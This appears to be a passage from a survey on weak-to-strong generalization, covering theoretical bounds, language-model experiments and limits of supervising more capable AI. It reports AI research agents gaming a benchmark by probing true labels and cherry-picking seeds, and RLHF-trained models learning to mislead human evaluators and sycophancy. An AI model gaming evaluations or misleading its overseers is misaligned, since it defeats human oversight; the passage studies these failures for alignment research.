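The examples show the model which concept to use, and the content of its answers comes from its own knowledge. When GPT-3.5 was given pirate-style examples, it answered a question about film in the same style and named Paul Newman.

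In the theory, the model weighs each concept by how well it explains the examples. The part of the error bound that comes from wrong concepts then shrinks with the number of examples n as exp(−nc²/(36σ²)), where σ² is the noise variance in the answers. With σ² = 0.1 and c = 0.5, reducing this part to 0.01 takes about 133 examples if the model initially gives the wanted concept a probability of 1%, and about 199 if that probability is 0.01%. Halving c quadruples both numbers, and if the initial probability is zero, no number of examples is enough. A teacher with c = 0.5 can have an error of 0.5, but the refined student's error still tends to zero as the numbers of examples and rewritten labels grow.

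The proof assumes that the model treats the examples as independent and updates on them by Bayes' rule, which real models do only roughly. Experiments gave the idea some support. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on a 100-question test after it learned the pirate style from two teachers. GPT-4o graded the answers out of 10.

| Training method | Content, Llama 2 teacher | Style, Llama 2 teacher | Content, Mistral teacher | Style, Mistral teacher |
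|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Chain through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Teacher's answers mixed with the student's own | 7.9 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The chain passed on the style along with many of the teachers' mistakes. Mixing in the student's own answers, which acts like a stronger pull towards the untuned model, preserved the content but lost most of the style. Only refinement did reasonably well on both. On mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 less accurate, while refinement improved its accuracy with all three teachers. The improvement for GPT-4o-mini was small.

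Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refinement with a prompt of fixed length nearly always leaves some weight on the wrong concepts, so the rewritten labels stay biased however many there are. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the error vanishes only as the prompts get longer.

They also prove that a better procedure exists. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's own outputs, estimates from the teacher's labels how often the target uses each concept, and combines the two. With enough data, it reaches the target exactly if the concepts are distinguishable and the teacher's version of each concept is closer to that concept than to any other. The researchers acknowledge that estimating all the concepts in a language model is impractical. In a small persona test, they approximated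 the procedure by clustering the strong model's answers and fine-tuning on the cluster most similar to the teacher's. The student picked up the persona without losing accuracy.

### Partial knowledge of the task

A teacher's labels can also combine elicitation with teaching. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer network learning a target that depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to an s-dimensional subspace. They prove that the student can find the direction with a number of teacher labels that grows as s^1.5, regardless of d.

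The teacher's accuracy still matters, because the theorem does not guarantee that the student will match the true direction more closely than the teacher does. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its teacher because it learns the task and keeps its other abilities, which the specialised teacher never had. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, units for the target task reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the true direction after 10,000 steps, and the correlation for units for a related task stayed near 1. After 20 million steps, ordinary fine-tuning on true labels had not finished learning the target task and had overwritten the related one. But the fine-tuning also used inputs from the whole space instead of the subspace, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the value of weak labels themselves.

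Moniri and Hassani analyse a student whose pretraining covers a different part of the task from the part its teacher has learned. The target depends on an easy direction, which the teacher has learned, and a hard one, which only the student has learned. After one large training step on the teacher's labels, the student has learned the easy direction and kept the hard one, but too much training can make it lose the latter.

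### How good the pretrained start must be

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines how close to the truth a student must start. The target is f(v\*·x), a nonlinear function of the input's position along one unknown direction v\*, and the teacher applies the same f along a somewhat wrong direction. The function is hard to learn because, as with z³ − 3z, neither its average slope nor its average curvature reveals v\*.

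A random starting direction in d dimensions has a correlation of only about 1/√d with v\*. If the number of training examples is proportional to d, a student that starts there makes no progress as d grows, even with true labels. It therefore does worse than any teacher whose correlation with v\* stays above some fixed value.

Principal component analysis represents pretraining by estimating the direction v along which unlabelled inputs vary most. The alignment coefficient ρ = |v·v\*| measures how relevant that direction is to the task. The proof requires the student's starting correlation with v\* to exceed a threshold τ that does not depend on d. Because the estimate of v is imperfect, ρ must be somewhat larger than τ. With ten unlabelled inputs per dimension and twice as much variance along v as along other directions, ρ must be at least 1.11τ.

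The proven thresholds for three example functions require the student to start very close to v\*, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the function. Even the loosest threshold requires a correlation above 0.994. Simulations suggest that about 50 degrees, a correlation of 0.64, can be enough.

Once the student is in this region, the bound on its squared distance from v\* falls during training towards

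7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here δ is the step size, G measures the noise in individual training steps, μ measures how steeply the true loss rises around v\*, and φ is the bias that the teacher's mistakes add to the gradient. Smaller steps reduce the first term, but reducing the second requires a better teacher.

This floor is too high to prove a gain over a teacher inside the region. The gradient on the teacher's labels is zero at the teacher's direction, so the paper's inequality bounds the teacher's squared distance from v\* by φ²/μ², which is at most half the floor. The theorem therefore guarantees a better direction only if the teacher is outside the region, and in that case the student was already closer to v\* before training. But principal component analysis determines a direction only up to sign, so the student still needs the teacher's labels to choose between v and −v, which is the simplest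 form of elicitation because there are only two known candidates.

The simulations show more than the theorem. In one, the teacher's correlation with v\* was 0.5 and ρ was 0.4, so the student began further from the truth than its teacher. With a suitable step size, it still overtook the teacher. This can happen when the student and teacher make different mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the direction halfway between the student and teacher has a correlation of 0.58, higher than either. With much longer training, students that had passed the teacher drifted back towards it.

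The paper also follows real language models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, also open, as students. Teachers with about a billion parameters labelled which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest students did not beat their teachers, and for Pythia this was true of roughly the first 15 versions. Student accuracy rose with later versions and then levelled off.

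These students had a new linear output layer on frozen features, so the experiment tests the value of good features rather than of a good starting predictor. Their accuracy also correlated with that of a linear classifier trained on true labels, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness task. That classifier's accuracy is roughly the highest the student could reach, so part of the improvement with pretraining comes from raising this limit.

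### Learning new features from a random start

A student can sometimes learn what its teacher cannot without pretraining. Oh and colleagues' ReLU student starts from small random weights and learns hard signals that its linear teacher misses. A hard signal can appear as ν or −ν, and the correct answer is the same for both. A linear model that responds positively to one must respond negatively to the other, but a ReLU network can use separate units for each. The student can learn these signals from a random start because some units already respond slightly to each version.

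How much data the student has determines what overtraining does to it. When data are scarce, the student memorises the noise in each example and fits all its labels, including the wrong ones. Whether this is harmful depends on

n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where n is the number of teacher-labelled examples, p is the share that contain both an easy and a hard signal, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signal, and σ² is the noise variance in each of d dimensions. Above some constant, the overfitting is benign and the student's error is close to zero. Below a smaller constant, it is harmful, and the error is at least 12% of the share of examples with only hard signals. The teacher is wrong on about half of those. Halving p means that the student needs four times as much data, and halving the strength of the hard signal means that it needs sixteen times as much.

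In the simulation where the teacher was 85.1% accurate, the expression is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. Both students fitted their labels. The student trained on 75 examples did no better than its teacher, but the one trained on 2,000 surpassed it without early stopping.

In the same simulation, the student with 20,000 examples did lose its gain, so more data can make overtraining worse. A student that mainly memorises noise avoids this because all examples keep a similar influence on training, so the correctly labelled majority determines what it learns about the hard signals.

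Oh and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern with images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, added noise around each digit, and asked whether pairs of digits were odd or even. The student scored 1.4 percentage points below its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points above it with 1,000, and only 0.7 above it with 2,500. The students' scores varied between runs by at least about as much as these differences.

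### Which limits remain

Wherever the student starts, its disagreement with the teacher still limits its gain over the teacher. How much training changes the student's predictions also limits how far it can improve on its own starting point. If L₀ and L_S are the student's losses before and after training, √L_S is at least √L₀ minus the root-mean-square change in its predictions.

The two-target argument for class labels also applies to squared error. If two targets are consistent with both the student's pretraining and the teacher's labels, and their average squared difference is D, the student's error is at least D/4 for one of them. Pretraining can increase the possible gain by ruling out one of the two targets before the teacher provides any labels.

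If the student's starting point is unrestricted, no useful lower bound on its error can depend on the teacher's error alone. With fixed features, a useful bound can be given in terms of the teacher's error, L₀ and r. When training changes the features, the student can leave the ball between its starting point and the labels, and no general bound is known. Most results for feature-learning networks give upper bounds on the student's error, each for a particular kind of network and target.

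A developer with some anchor labels can at least estimate L₀, L_T and r before training. If r is larger than L₀, the student already shares so much of the teacher's error that even a small uniform move towards the teacher's labels will make the student worse.

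## Gains measured in language models

There is no theorem for how much a large language model can gain over its teacher when training changes every layer, so researchers have had to measure it. The measured gains range from almost nothing to nearly the whole gap between the teacher and the student's ceiling. The limits described so far concern students that learn from teacher labels alone. Some of the measured gains do not test those limits, because several methods published as "weak-to-strong" also give the student true rewards or checked answers.

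### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The first kind of task was answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, a standard step in training chatbots, in which the model predicts which of several replies people prefer.

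| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR as the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

On the language datasets, PGR rose when the student was larger and fell when the teacher was smaller. Both changes widen the size gap between teacher and student, so the gap alone does not determine PGR.

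Early stopping helped, as the theory predicts, but much less than in random feature models. In reward modelling, stopping each student at its most accurate point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 compared with choosing the stopping point from the teacher's labels. Finding the most accurate point requires true labels, so Burns and colleagues treat this kind of stopping as a diagnostic rather than a usable method.

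Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the labels, helped far more on the language datasets. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse, and on some datasets it had little effect or hurt performance. The term seems to provide some of the benefit of early stopping. For students much larger than their teachers, it reduced the advantage of the best stopping point over the one chosen using the teacher's labels from about 15 points to about 5.

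To improve results on reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Combining this with stopping training at the best point brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

The students also learned more from the weak labels than was apparent from their answers. On some of the language datasets, a linear classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's internal representation, and 78% using the representation after the model had trained on the teacher's labels. A model fully fine-tuned on true labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the representation, so part of the shortfall lay in the student's final output.

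These students learned only from teacher labels, except in the runs that used true labels to choose a stopping point or train the linear classifier. Burns and colleagues checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, but they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

### Learning which labels to trust

A teacher that is wrong half the time may still be right nearly always on some recognisable set of questions. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to recognise such questions. The network takes the teacher's internal state at the end of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, it learned from true labels on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It then scored the teacher's answers on five other question sets, and the student trained only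 on the answers with the highest scores.

The table gives average accuracy on those five sets. The teachers were the smallest models of each family, OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher labels | Trusted teacher labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
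| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Of the eight students in the experiment, two did significantly worse with trusted labels than with true labels, one did significantly better, and the other five did about equally well with either.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the untrained student's score, instead of the teacher's, as the baseline for recovery. By this measure, OLMo2-13B recovers 12% of the possible improvement when trained on random teacher labels and 96% when trained on trusted labels. The PGRs are 83% and 99%, but the student has a PGR of 81% before any training because it starts 31 points ahead of its teacher.

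The student saw only teacher labels, but the network that selected them was trained on true labels. With the Qwen teacher, which was wrong on 47% of questions, about 98% of the selected labels were correct. Selection had therefore removed most of the teacher's errors. The student learned from the questions its teacher could handle and then had to do well on the rest, much like Lang and colleagues' student on the film reviews that its teacher had left unlabelled. The column for random teacher labels is the cleaner test of the limits. The method also depends on the form of the task. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on others, but its predictions got worse when the task changed to chess.

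Some of the gain had little to do with the teacher's knowledge. When OLMo2-1B trained on random labels of its own, its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 49.0%, and with true labels it reached only 49.6%. In competition mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on answers from three teachers, including Qwen3-8B itself.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, random teacher labels | Student, true labels |
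|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 28.4% |

The student scored 18.9% before training, and changing the teacher changed its score after training by barely a percentage point. The teachers' accuracies were measured on the test problems, and the teachers may have done much better on the training problems. Even so, the results suggest that training mainly taught the student to use abilities it already had.

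### Distillation on the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and a teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, or word fragment, along the way. The student then moves towards those probabilities. If the teacher is weak, this pulls the student down to its level. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, therefore build an artificial teacher from three models. They take the student's original scores for each possible token and add a multiple α of the difference between two smaller models' scores:

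artificial teacher = original student + α × (better small model − worse small model).

The better model can be an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and the worse one can be the same model before that training. The two can also be ordinary models of different sizes. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
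|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model | 1.7% | 18.8% |
| 4B model | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| 4B expert after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| 8B student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| 8B student imitating the expert | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| 8B student, expert minus 4B model | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| 8B student, 4B model minus 0.6B model | 23.0% | 58.8% |

The student trained on the expert's difference overtook the expert in mathematics but not in programming. The expert counts as weak only because it is smaller, since at the start it solved almost three times as many mathematics problems as the student. The expert had learned from checked answers, while the student learned only from the models' probabilities.

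The pair of ordinary models is a purer case, because both were worse than the student and the method added no checked answers. A third variant gives correct hints to one copy of a small model and wrong hints to another. The correct hints come from reference solutions, so the labels draw directly on true answers.

A squared-error example shows how two poor models can help a better one. Let the target be A, the student predict 0.8A, and the two small models predict 0.5A and 0.2A. Their squared errors are 0.04A², 0.25A² and 0.64A². The difference between the small models is 0.3A, and adding α = 2/3 of it to the student's prediction gives exactly A. This is consistent with the quadratic limit because the teacher, in the theory's terms, is the combination of all three models that produces the labels, and that combination has no error. The method works if the difference between the small models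 points in the opposite direction to the student's error and α is about right. With α = 2, the student would end at 1.4A, with a squared error of 0.16A².

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the weak model a smaller role. Their student learns from true rewards, such as whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Let g be the update that these rewards call for, and let d be the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the weak teacher's scores, scaled to length 1. The student instead follows

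g + λ(d·g)d, with λ ≥ 0,

which enlarges the part of g that lies along d, whether it agrees with the teacher's change or opposes it. The new update is zero only where g is zero, so the teacher changes how fast the student learns without adding a target of its own. Students with 8 billion parameters reached the level of their 4-billion-parameter teachers with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, and then surpassed them. This is a useful saving, but it is no test of what teacher labels alone can do.

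*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strong student frozen. The student and a weak model take turns writing a chain of reasoning, and the student gives the final answer. On 96 abstract visual puzzles, the large model Inkling scored at best 78.1% alone and 81.6% with help from a smaller model, which had learned from correct answers how to assist a frozen copy of itself. In another experiment, a small helper without this training made the student slightly less accurate.

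### A search by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had found much better training methods than people had. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

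Their better methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to discount:

- One, with a PGR of 0.93, looked for a direction in the student's internal representation that separates the better reply from the worse one without using any labels. It gave more weight to examples on which this direction agreed with the teacher, and then adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.
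- Another, at 0.78, estimated how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and combined each label with the untrained student's opinion by Bayes' rule.
- A third, at 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's representation. The agents called it "overlap density", the term that Shin and colleagues use for a related idea.

These methods train the student on teacher labels and unlabelled data, but the search for them relied on true labels. The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and receive the true PGR each time, so the test set in effect became part of the search. Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one prediction at a time and inferring its true label from the change in score. On programming tasks, some ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated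 Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, says the team detected and disqualified such entries. But even without cheating, a method can benefit from thousands of comparisons with the true labels.

Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, where it still did twice as well as the best method tuned by people. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues suspect that it relied too heavily on the untrained student's judgement, which was poor for code. They also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using data on which replies were more helpful. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

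### Disagreement and shared mistakes

A student's gain cannot exceed its rate of disagreement with the teacher, so its agreement with the teacher is worth measuring directly. On a question with two possible answers,

agreement − teacher's accuracy = copied mistakes − new mistakes.

Copied mistakes are those the student shares with the teacher, and new mistakes are those the student makes on questions the teacher got right. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it on 80% of questions, copied mistakes exceed new ones by 10 percentage points.

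Burns and colleagues found that student-teacher agreement after ordinary fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students fell short mostly because they copied the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, although they had more capacity to do so. The confidence term reduced copying further. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on a two-answer task means that the student corrected more than half of its teacher's mistakes.

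The direction of these results fits the misfit theorem, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that the gain did not exactly equal the misfit in GPT-2 models. The theorem requires the student to find the closest fit to its labels, which a language model fine-tuned for a short time may not do.

The mistakes that teacher and student share before training also matter. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity as

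κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would show if their mistakes were unrelated. For two-answer questions, models that are right 70% and 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them. If they in fact agree on 81%, κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and, where there are more than two options, counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

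Goel and colleagues trained the student in each of 12 model pairs on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. This agrees with the theory in which a small move towards the labels helps only if the two models' errors do not overlap too much. It also agrees with the finding of Dong and colleagues that students inherit noise in shared features. The evidence is a correlation across tasks, so some other property of the tasks could explain part of it. If the relation is causal, gains may get harder to find, because Goel and colleagues also observed that more capable language models make more similar mistakes.

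### Whether more teacher labels eventually hurt

Burns and colleagues expected a language model that perfectly fitted unlimited teacher labels to end up copying its teacher, as in the random feature models, with a PGR of zero. Their reward-modelling results show the start of such a decline. Each training step in the first pass through the data uses new examples, so the student sees more labels the longer it trains. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the first pass ended when it was much larger than its teacher, but usually kept rising when the two were closer in size.

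Busbridge and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale, with language models trained on real text to match their teachers' probabilities for the next token, never the true next token itself. The students started from random weights, so any gain over the teacher had to come from this training. When the teacher had 2.72 billion parameters or fewer, larger students overtook it if they were trained with enough computing power.

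The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results has the form

L_S = L_T + h × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c.

The losses here are cross-entropies on real text, N is the student's size, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants, and h is a positive factor that depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have learned from real text. As N and D grow, the last term vanishes and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. If this is right, a student whose loss has fallen below its teacher's must eventually lose that advantage.

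But that limit is only indirect evidence, because Busbridge and colleagues built it into the formula before fitting. The formula cannot describe a student with a lower loss than its teacher, since its last term is always positive. It predicts losses to within about 1%, or 0.025 at a loss of 2.5, so the fit could look good and still miss small leads.

Li and Cai proved that a teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling are not enough to predict the gain. Yet Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only through the teacher's loss. All their models had the same design and learned from the same kind of text, so teachers with equal losses probably made similar mistakes. Teachers from different model families, or human teachers, may make different ones. In their experiments, beyond some point, teachers with lower loss produced worse students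 because the teachers' predictions were harder to imitate.

### No exponent yet

Medvedev and colleagues fitted the exponent p in L_S ≈ C × L_T^p for random feature networks, but nobody seems to have done so for language models. The law of Busbridge and colleagues comes closest, but its exponents are not estimates of p. Cross-entropy includes the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. To estimate p, one would have to subtract that part from both the student's and the teacher's losses and compare many teachers with the same student.

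PGR gives a rough indication of the exponent relating the student's gap to the teacher's. The student's remaining gap to its ceiling is (1 − PGR) times the teacher's gap. If PGR were the same for all teachers, the two gaps would shrink in proportion and the exponent would be 1. But Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose as the teacher improved on language datasets and chess puzzles, so the student's gap must have shrunk faster than the teacher's. For example, if the teacher's gap halves while PGR rises from 25% to 50%, the student's gap falls to a third of its former size, giving an exponent of about 1.6.

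Those numbers are invented, and even real ones would not test the quadratic limit, because they measure accuracy rather than squared error and come from pretrained students, which do not start from zero. A proper test would train a new output layer from zero on frozen features, measure its squared error, and use teachers whose errors span at least a factor of ten.

### Why a measured gain is not a limit

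An experiment can show that a training method achieves a certain gain, but not that a larger gain is impossible. The two Qwen models that the agents worked with had a PGR of 0.23 after a week of human effort and 0.97 after five more days of searching, with no change to the teacher or the student. The poor results in reward modelling in 2023 may likewise be due more to ordinary fine-tuning than to the limits of the labels.

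A student's PGR can exceed 1. The ceiling comes from one method of training on true labels, and a better method would raise it. Goel and colleagues argue that the usual estimate of the ceiling is also too low because the teacher and student each have knowledge that the other lacks. A student that combined the two, they say, could pass the usual ceiling.

A high PGR can also overstate what the labels contributed, as it does for the untrained OLMo2-13B. An experiment can isolate the labels' contribution only if it reports the student's accuracy both before and after training. Establishing a limit requires an argument that covers every training method, such as the bound from disagreement or the two targets that fit the same labels.

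## What the limits imply for supervising more capable systems

The quadratic limit does not apply directly when people supervise a more capable language model. Human raters usually choose between answers instead of predicting numbers, they can be overconfident, and the student has already learned a great deal. How far the student can surpass its labels is still limited by how much it disagrees with them, and by the existence of different targets that fit them equally well.

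A system that learns from a person can therefore be more accurate than that person. But the proofs that a student will improve on its teacher depend on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, so they do not automatically apply when the teacher is a person.

### Scattered and shared mistakes

Random mistakes do little lasting harm, because a student with enough labels averages them out. Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters by making several sets of labels with the same number of wrong answers. Students often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random, but they copied the mistakes much sooner when all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn.

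In a more controlled test, teacher and student were linear classifiers that used the same representation of science questions. The teacher saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. The student barely improved on the teacher's labels, but when it was trained on randomly flipped labels of the same accuracy, it far surpassed them. Burns and colleagues then added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it had removed the noise and kept the teacher's own mistakes.

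Human raters make both independent errors and shared ones, and averaging more ratings reduces only the independent ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state while working biases ratings in a consistent direction on certain prompts, and that raters who work under similar conditions can share this bias. In one of its examples, the probability of preferring a given reply shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. Collecting more ratings would only measure the 0.53 more precisely. Suppose each rater's score has an independent error with variance 1, and all raters share a further error with variance 0.1. The average of 100 raters has an expected squared error of 0.11, and averaging 10,000 raters only lowers it to 0.1001.

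Giving people more time to check a model's work does not always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Training a model can also make its supervisor's judgments less accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this raised human approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. After the training, evaluators accepted substantially more wrong answers, and on a question-answering task they were more often fully confident when they did.

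Nearly all the theory assumes that the teacher is fixed and that the inputs it labels are chosen without regard to its weaknesses. In RLHF, the student produces the answers that people rate, and training favours any wrong answer that people mistake for a right one. The raters' error rate measured before training can therefore be far lower than their error rate on the trained student's answers.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, shows why some mistakes survive training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students correct irregular mistakes in their labels because the intended behaviour explains the labels more simply. Agreeing with the user is also simple, and it earns a lot of reward when raters like agreement, so models learn it.

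One proposed remedy is to describe the evaluator in every training prompt. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model judged whether a user's answer to a sum was right, and it could earn reward for wrongly agreeing. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a description that had never appeared in training. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions.

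The method worked in only six of nine runs, and it needs someone who can already describe the bias. The rewards also helped the student somewhat, because the less suggestible evaluators rewarded a correct rejection more than wrongful agreement. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the descriptions raised the score from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model scored 82.0% before any training on biased answers.

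### Mistakes the student can predict

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman system. First, their students had not learned to predict the mistakes of small language models, and larger students copied fewer of them. A future model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including when the rater is wrong.

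"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an extreme test in which a sentence added to each question gave the teacher's answer, so the student could match the teacher's labels by repeating it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With an added loss term that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although some tasks still showed a real gain.

The theory of early stopping leads to the same result. In the running example, where the target is A and the labels are 0.9A + 0.3B, it helps only because the student learns A much faster than B. If it learned both at the same speed and had learned a share u of each, its error would be

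(1 − 0.9u)² + (0.3u)² = 1 − 1.8u + 0.9u².

This keeps falling until it reaches the teacher's error, 0.10, at u = 1, so the student does not beat its teacher at any stopping time. The same would be true if the student learned B faster than A. Human biases that are prominent in a student's representation would behave like a B that is learned faster.

The experiment gives a worst case rather than a forecast, because human supervisors don't print the answer beside the question. But it shows that larger size alone doesn't keep a student from copying its supervisor. The larger students in 2023 may have copied less because they were unfamiliar with the mistakes small models make, whereas more capable systems will be familiar with human mistakes.

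### Tasks the student has already met

The second difference is that human writing contains no examples of superhuman performance, so superhuman abilities may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably met many of the tasks during pretraining, for example as science questions on websites, so the student had already seen in human writing what good answers look like.

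One experiment tested whether students gain only when they have seen the labels before. It used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to teach students that had learned from images without any class labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. One student reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. They recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their own ceilings. Students can therefore surpass their teacher without having seen the labels before, though these students had still seen plenty of ordinary images, and recognising objects is not a superhuman task.

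Weak labels can also limit a student that is already good at the task. On chess puzzles, some large models did worse after training on a much weaker teacher's answers than with no puzzle training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested models on guessing a blogger's gender from their writing, which pretrained models do far better than people. Prompting the models with weak human labels did not bring out their full ability.

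The same work shows why developers cannot discard the labels. Its method uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of answers that is coherent according to the model. One test defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance because it did not associate mentioning the sun with poetic quality. Even poor labels would have contained some evidence of this preference.

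Real tasks often lie between these cases. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that pose three challenges: some other feature is more prominent to the model than truth, one answer is much more common, or some questions have no clear answer. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that use correct labels only for easy questions. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

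### Average error and rare failures

Even a proven gain would apply only to the average error. A student with average error L_S can have an error as high as L_S/p on a group of inputs that makes up a share p of the total. For example, if a teacher has L_T = 0.01 and its student reaches the quadratic limit, the student's error is about 0.0001. That student may still have a squared error of 1 on one input in ten thousand, which is as bad as predicting zero on a typical input, or a squared error of 100 on one input in a million.

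A student can also make fewer errors than its teacher overall but do worse on the cases that matter most. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of requests but always recognises the 0.1% that are dangerous. A student that is wrong on 5% of requests, including all the dangerous ones, has halved the error rate, but at a million requests a day it would miss a thousand dangerous requests that the teacher would have caught.

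These averages assume that inputs arrive at random, but a system that searches for highly rated answers will find those rated highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top rating to one bad answer in 10,000. A system that generates 10,000 independent answers and keeps the highest-rated one has a 63% chance of generating at least one such bad answer. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether a reward model that scores well on ordinary test data will still work once another model trains against it.

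In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compare AI oversight with industries that have numerical safety targets, citing US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer fails on no more than one in 100,000 decisions, it would have to judge about 300,000 randomly sampled decisions without an error. Accuracy on a test of a few thousand questions provides almost no evidence about failures this rare.

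The required rate also depends on how often the system gets a chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if failure at any round of oversight were permanent. With a 1% chance of failure per round, the chance of avoiding failure drops to one half after 69 rounds.

### Why unlabelled data cannot show a gain

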